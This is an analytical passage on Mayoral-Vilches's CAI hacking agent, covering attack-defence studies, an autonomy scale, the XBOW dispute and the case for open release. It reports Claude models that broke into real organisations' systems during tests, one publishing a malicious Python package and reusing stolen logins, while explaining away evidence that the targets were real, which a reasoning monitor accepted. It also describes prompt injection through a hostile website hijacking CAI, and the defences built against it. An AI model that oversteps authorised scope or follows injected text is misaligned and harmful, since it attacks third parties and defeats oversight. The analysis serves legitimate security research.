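Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this in an October 2025 study (first author Francesco Balassone). They ran 23 attack-and-defence matches on HackTheBox, each lasting 15 minutes. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to attack the rival's machine and one to protect its own. This produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The last column in the table gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the data.

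| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Attacker captures a flag | 6 | 13.0% | 6–26% |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender does both and the rival never gets in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

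Defenders looked far better than attackers when any repair counted as a success, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Their advantage disappeared when they also had to keep services running, because their repairs often broke something else. The researchers found no significant difference between attackers' success at getting in and defenders' success under either of the stricter standards, which they describe as "near-parity".

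Finding no significant difference between two things does not show that they are equal. Attackers got in 13 percentage points more often than defenders met the strictest definition of success, and the interval around that gap runs from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. The data are therefore as consistent with a large advantage for attackers as with none. By a standard calculation, the study would have needed about 155 attempts each at attack and defence, rather than 46, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points. To support parity, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then collect enough matches to rule out a larger one.

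They also chose a statistical method that, by their own account, makes differences harder to find. That is a cautious choice for showing that a difference exists, but it makes a claim of no difference easier to support.

The comparison also tightens the definition of success only for defence. An attack counts as successful once the attacker gets into a machine, which is just the first stage. If the attacker has to capture a flag, the attack rate drops to 13.0%, slightly below the defence rate under its strictest definition. Short matches probably held attackers back, since a full break-in takes several steps, and 12 of the 23 matches were draws. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

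The study shows that attackers do not inevitably have an advantage when both sides have the same model and the same 15 minutes. But the contest left out much of what worries the pessimists, because a defending agent could install a repair at once, without having to warn customers or work around old equipment. The researchers accept that their result may not carry over to settings with those constraints. The robot makers that left flaws unfixed are closer to what the pessimists have in mind. HackTheBox closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can extend the series there.

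### Defended networks

In the April 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues moved the contest to cyber ranges and gave most attacks an hour or more. They first sent an attacking agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, into networks with no active defender. It captured 41% of the flags across eight networks on MHBench, an open-source platform, and 52% in a 15-machine HackTheBox lab. It also took over the systems in two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, three of whose staff are co-authors. The researchers found that the agent had looked up published solutions in one HackTheBox run where it appeared to do better.

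They then added defending agents and reported that attackers' success fell from 41–100% to 0–55%. On MHBench, the result depended on how much of the network the defenders controlled:

| Defence | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
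| One central agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The 0–55% range leaves out the second row, where attackers still took 60% to 70% of the flags. When an agent protected one web server out of ten, the attacker moved to the other nine.

The zeros also need a qualification, because on the larger network the defenders blocked traffic so thoroughly that they made every server unreachable. The researchers counted this as complete protection and did not measure whether the network was still usable. In the October study, the defenders succeeded less than half as often when they had to keep services running. A central agent cost as little as $1.31 per session, but that figure does not account for the loss of service.

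The professional exercises were more realistic. The defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The researchers tried Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders. Alias2-mini is a small model from Alias Robotics that customers can run on their own hardware.

| Exercise | Defender | Machines lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
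| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Hospital group and government agency | None | all 15, plus one outside the original map | about 48 h over several sessions |
| Hospital group and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Hospital group and government agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 defended against an attacker using the same model. The defender knew the network and had time to prepare. It changed the staff passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new staff passwords in its records and took over the network. The defence delayed the takeover by about eight hours and saved five machines.

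alias2-mini had a mixed record. It was a poor attacker, with no flags on MHBench and one of 27 in the HackTheBox lab. As a defender it matched Opus 4.6 on MHBench. On the company network it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had missed. But it changed no staff passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender at all. The researchers blame instructions written for Opus 4.6, which is possible, but they did not test alias2-mini with better ones.

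In the second exercise, alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own machine rather than the firewalls, and it monitored a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker still failed, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. This makes the zero for Opus 4.6 less impressive, though Opus 4.6 did detect and block the attacker. The defended runs were also shorter. The researchers ended both within seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress, while the undefended network fell only after about 48 hours of attack. The attacker took three of the undefended network's machines in the first session, which lasted just over four hours.

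These results come from very few runs. The paper gives one result for each of 16 defended setups on MHBench, and each defending model ran once on each professional exercise. The researchers acknowledge that agents behave differently from run to run and that single runs are not enough.

They nevertheless propose defended ranges as a benchmark that will stay useful, because attackers and defenders will improve together. But a range can't separate good attackers from bad ones if they all score zero, just as it can't if they all win. Scores also depend on the defending model, so testers can compare results from different years only if they keep the same defender, and newer attackers may then all beat it.

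## His arguments on human oversight and open release

Mayoral-Vilches wants people to supervise hacking agents, but he also wants anyone to be able to download one. These positions are in tension because whoever downloads CAI decides how closely to supervise it.

### Automation and autonomy

In a June 2025 paper that he wrote alone, Mayoral-Vilches accused the security industry of selling automated tools as autonomous ones. He defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human help, as when a factory robot makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system, in his account, must perceive its surroundings, reason about uncertainty and adapt its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers did not program it to handle.

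He grades security tools on six levels, which he adapted from the scale for self-driving cars published by the engineering body SAE.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, with no tools at all | None; he thinks it practically impossible |
| 1 | A person, using tools for specific jobs | Metasploit, a standard toolkit for testers |
| 2 | A language model suggests a plan and a person carries it out | The 2023 PentestGPT |
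| 3 | AI scans and attacks in well-defined cases; a person handles exceptions and repairs | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | AI covers the whole job, including repairs, with some human oversight | CAI |
| 5 | AI does everything, in all conditions, with nobody involved | None; he thinks it may stay theoretical |

He mainly criticizes XBOW, a penetration-testing agent from a startup of the same name, which reached first place on the US leaderboard of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne in June 2025. The company's announcement, *The Road to Top 1*, called the agent "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input. It also said the company's security team had reviewed the agent's nearly 1,060 reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the agent was not autonomous because people were filtering out its mistakes.

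XBOW says instead that HackerOne's policy on automated tools required the review. GitHub's bug bounty similarly requires anyone who uses a scanner or an AI assistant to validate the output before submitting it. The review alone therefore does not show that the agent needed help. XBOW's results are better evidence for Mayoral-Vilches's position. Even after the review, HackerOne's records listed 209 reports as merely informative and 208 as duplicates, while programme owners had resolved 130 and triaged 303. XBOW says many of the informative reports described real flaws of a kind that the programme excluded.

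XBOW does not seem to have answered the paper directly, but its founder, Oege de Moor, defended the "autonomous" label in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. He said the agent is completely autonomous once somebody has given it a target and perhaps a login. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that it was "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is probably the fairest description. XBOW was still calling the product autonomous two months later, in *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

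Mayoral-Vilches and XBOW agree on more than their wording suggests. XBOW confirms each flaw with automatic checks it calls validators, which Mayoral-Vilches dismisses as scripted tests that cannot judge a new kind of case. But according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW also credits its success to fixed checks, because he does not trust a language model's report that a flaw exists.

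Mayoral-Vilches worries that if a vendor tells buyers a tool is autonomous, they may stop watching it just when it meets something it cannot handle. In security, an opponent is looking for exactly those situations. His concern is plausible, but he names no buyer who made this mistake.

### Problems with the scale

The scale does not clearly fit CAI. Mayoral-Vilches writes that a system that needs human clicks to proceed is at Level 3 at most, and that a system a person can veto is not at Level 5. He places CAI at Level 4 but describes a human supervisor who oversees its choices. This is consistent with his rule if CAI lets people step in but never waits for their approval. But he also says that Level 4 systems "still require human oversight", and his conclusion puts XBOW and CAI together at "Levels 3-4", so it is unclear what separates them.

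The car comparison doesn't help, because his Level 4 is closer to Level 3 on SAE's scale. A car at SAE's Level 4 works only in certain places or conditions, but within those limits nobody has to be ready to take over. An earlier version of his scale, in the April 2025 paper on CAI, stopped at Level 4, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described as "full autonomy". Two months later, he objected to the same phrase in XBOW's marketing.

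A deeper problem is that the scale mixes what a system can do with what its owner allows it to do. If an owner runs two copies of one agent and sets the second to ask permission before each attack, both have the same skills and make the same mistakes, but his rule puts the second at Level 3 or below. An owner could also raise a bad agent's level by removing the approval step. Buyers need to know how often an agent is wrong and who can stop it, and they can't learn either from a single number. His June 2025 definition of autonomy was about the ability to adapt, but in a footnote to the January 2026 overview, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tie autonomy to delegated decision-making, which is about permission.

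Other researchers have tried to separate the two. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats autonomy as at least five things, including how long a task lasts and how much authority the agent has, and mostly avoids assigning a single level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a scale by Feng and colleagues based only on the user's role, which ranges from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. Still, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

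*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) adopts his Level 5 as a goal and lists what is still missing: confirming that a repair worked, adjusting the scope of a test safely, guaranteeing that the agent does no damage, and persuading regulators to accept its reports. Better models alone will not achieve the last of these, because it depends on regulators' permission.

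### The 2028 forecast and "superintelligence"

Mayoral-Vilches is less cautious about the future. In the April 2025 abstract, he predicts that by 2028 "most cybersecurity actions will be autonomous, with humans teleoperating". Teleoperation is remote control by a person, so by his own definition a teleoperated system is not autonomous. In the introduction, he makes a weaker forecast for the same year, that AI testing tools will outnumber human testers. That could come true without AI doing most of the work, since one company can run thousands of copies. Agents have improved so quickly since then that some version of the abstract's forecast may well prove right, but he does not say how to count "actions".

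The January 2026 overview describes a path to "cybersecurity superintelligence", AI that outperforms the best people in nearly all security disciplines and industries under real-world conditions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see three stages: PentestGPT advised a person who did the work, CAI did the work under a human operator, and game theory now helps CAI choose a strategy while a person supervises.

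Much of the researchers' evidence concerns speed, above all the claim that CAI works 3,600 times faster than people on specific tasks. The closest match to that figure in the April data is another very easy puzzle that, like SpookyPass, has an implausibly long human time. The researchers concede that delegated decision-making is still "out of scope" in real incident response.

The overview is more useful on supervisors. The researchers note that automation in aviation and medicine made the operator's job harder in some ways, because operators had to stay able to take over a system they rarely controlled. They add that human intuition may not be enough to supervise agents that plan faster than people can. If they are right, a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than the June 2025 paper implies.

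### When agents exceed their instructions

Accidents at Anthropic show what such a supervisor would face. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

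In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it.

In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. These agents adapted for hours without help, so they had much of the ability that Mayoral-Vilches calls autonomy, but nobody had authorised the attacks, and the prompts had not said which systems were off limits.

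Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. Users of CAI do tell it to attack things, so that assessment does not cover them. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and the company says its new live monitors reliably catch such actions. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. A person who relies on an agent's own account could make the same mistake.

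Cutting off the internet would have prevented these four cases, but a penetration test of a live website needs a connection. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Hijacked agents

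An agent can also do harm if an outsider takes control of it. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI reads, and the AI follows it as an instruction. Security agents are especially exposed because they routinely read material from systems that may be hostile, and they have the tools to act on what they read.

Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle found this flaw in CAI and reported it to the developers. In the 2025 study that followed, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed that the owner of a hostile website could use a test of the site to take control of the tester's computer or obtain the tester's secret keys. The attack could take under 20 seconds, which leaves a human supervisor little time to react.

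They trace the flaw to attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text. Roughly, Q represents what information is relevant to each piece of text, K represents what each piece can be matched on, and V represents the information it carries. Dividing by √d keeps the match scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The formula doesn't record whether a piece of text came from the user or from a stranger's website. Developers can label the sources and train a model to follow the labels, but this behavior is learned, and attackers can look for wording that gets around it. The attacks succeeded even though CAI was already labelling outside text as data.

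Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a flaw in which a website treats text from an outsider as code and runs it in a visitor's browser. In both cases, software confuses data with instructions. Cross-site scripting troubled websites for two decades, and they expect a similar struggle with prompt injection. If anything, prompt injection is harder to prevent, because code has a strict grammar that lets a web developer mark text so that the browser won't run it, and ordinary language has no equivalent.

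The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Before they added defences, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, or 91.4%; afterwards, none did. The defences have four layers:

- isolation, which runs the agent in a disposable environment to limit the damage from a hijacking;
- screening of material from outside before the agent reads it;
- a block on writing files that contain suspicious code;
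- checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, partly by another AI model.

No attack succeeded in the second round, which is encouraging, but the researchers built the defences knowing which attacks would be used, and some of the filters look for patterns found in those attacks. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 140 attempts repeated 14 variants. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 2% would be unlikely. If the 14 variants are the real sample, the rate for similar new variants could be as high as 19%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the public filters and designs an attack to get past them. Paying outsiders to try this would be a stronger test.

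Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning accept much of this. They write of the defences' "inherent fragility", because any new model ability may open a way around them, and warn that an intruder might escape from the isolated environment. They also point out that one working technique could compromise thousands of installations.

### The case for open release

In their April 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give three reasons for making such a tool available to everyone. First, strong attackers already have AI; the paper cites a North Korean centre with about 90 specialists working on AI for hacking. Second, small organisations lack comparable help, because a few platforms dominate the bug-bounty market and mostly serve large firms. Third, an open tool shows the public what models can really do.

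The second premise is the strongest. A small manufacturer that cannot afford a penetration test may be able to afford a few dollars in model fees, although it still has to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. The first premise is about governments and barely applies to a criminal who has no team of specialists. The third supports publishing test results more than publishing the tool, though outsiders can check the results more easily if they have both.

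In support of the third premise, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accuse the major AI companies of understating their models' hacking ability for commercial reasons, by testing them without proper tools, in single exchanges or on simplified puzzles. As evidence, they cite their test of seven models on 23 contest puzzles, in which the simple agent could only run commands.

| Model | Puzzles solved out of 23 |
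|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 |
| o3-mini | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, larger version | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, smaller version | 8 |

OpenAI had said that o3-mini did not advance real-world exploitation enough to count as a medium risk. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say o3-mini's 14 solutions "directly contradict" that. But only Claude solved a hard puzzle, and o3-mini's success on easy and medium contest puzzles doesn't contradict OpenAI's assessment, because such puzzles are a long way from real-world exploitation. OpenAI had also warned that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since better tools could raise them. The researchers take this caveat as a hint of deliberate underreporting, but it reads more naturally as a disclosure. Anthropic's statement that Claude did not yet match expert hackers fits CAI's results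 on HackTheBox machines at the time.

The experiment compares models with one another, so it does not show that a company's tests understate a model's abilities. To show that, the researchers would have needed to run the company's tests and their own on the same model and the same puzzles. They also conclude that closed models do better than open ones, but they count DeepSeek V3 as closed, although anyone can download it. They want companies to test models with full access to tools and have outsiders verify the results, which is sensible even if their accusation is unproven.

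### Who gains from an open tool

The best objection to open release follows from Mayoral-Vilches's own claims. If CAI lets amateurs find flaws at the rate of experts, it does the same for amateur criminals, who gain more than a government team that already has the skills. He can't count the benefit to amateurs without also counting this danger. Both are uncertain, because his bug-bounty trial was too weak to establish how much CAI helps a beginner.

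*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes CAI agents used for both attack and defence. An attacking agent took over a humanoid and a robot lawnmower. The robots were then enrolled in the Robot Immune System, which now includes a CAI agent as a defender, and the paper presents this as the remedy. The demonstration supports the idea that defenders can use the same technology as attackers, but the defence helps only owners who install it, and attackers can act before they do.

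Releasing CAI is also hard to undo, because Alias Robotics cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. CAI needs a language model, so a company that hosts one can still limit an attacker's use of CAI by closing their account. This safeguard becomes less effective as downloadable models improve, since nobody can switch those off remotely.

No attack with CAI appears to be publicly documented, but that is weak evidence of safety, because users run it on their own machines. There is plenty of evidence that people misuse comparable agents. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Handley (2026) reports in *España registra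 su primer ciberataque ejecutado por un agente de IA* that in September 2026 Spain received its first notification of a personal-data breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent kept looking for weaknesses without anyone directing each step, though Handley cautions that this does not mean it chose to attack of its own will.

The Anthropic cases support both sides. Attackers misused a closed model, so keeping a tool closed does not prevent misuse. But Anthropic could see the misuse and stop it, which the maker of a downloaded tool usually cannot do.

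Anthropic restricted access further in November 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This is close to what Mayoral-Vilches objects to, since a company decides which defenders get the best tools. It also makes his 2025 accusation look dated, because Anthropic is restricting a model over abilities he said companies were playing down.

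### Licences and European control

CAI is less open than the slogan suggests. The April 2025 paper offered the code under an MIT licence "for research purposes". An MIT licence normally lets anyone use, change and sell software for any purpose, so the added phrase is a restriction. By February 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were listing a dual MIT and proprietary licence. Alias Robotics also sells an edition with unlimited use of its alias1 model. The same paper declares no competing interests, although it promotes the company's models and 15 of its 17 authors give Alias Robotics as their affiliation.

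Mayoral-Vilches also makes a political case for CAI. In the April 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argue that Europe needs its own security AI, built to fit European rules on AI, data protection and network security, and they present CAI as a chance at "technological sovereignty". González (2026) writes in *El sector de la ciberseguridad se enfrenta a su peor enemigo* that the subject has become more pressing in Spain since incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reopened the debate in the summer of 2026.

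An open framework gives Europe some independence because no foreign supplier can withdraw the code. But that independence depends more on the model, and CAI achieved many of its best results with Claude, an American model. Mayoral-Vilches faults XBOW for depending on US models, but CAI also depended on them in 2025. His answer is the alias models, which his company sells.
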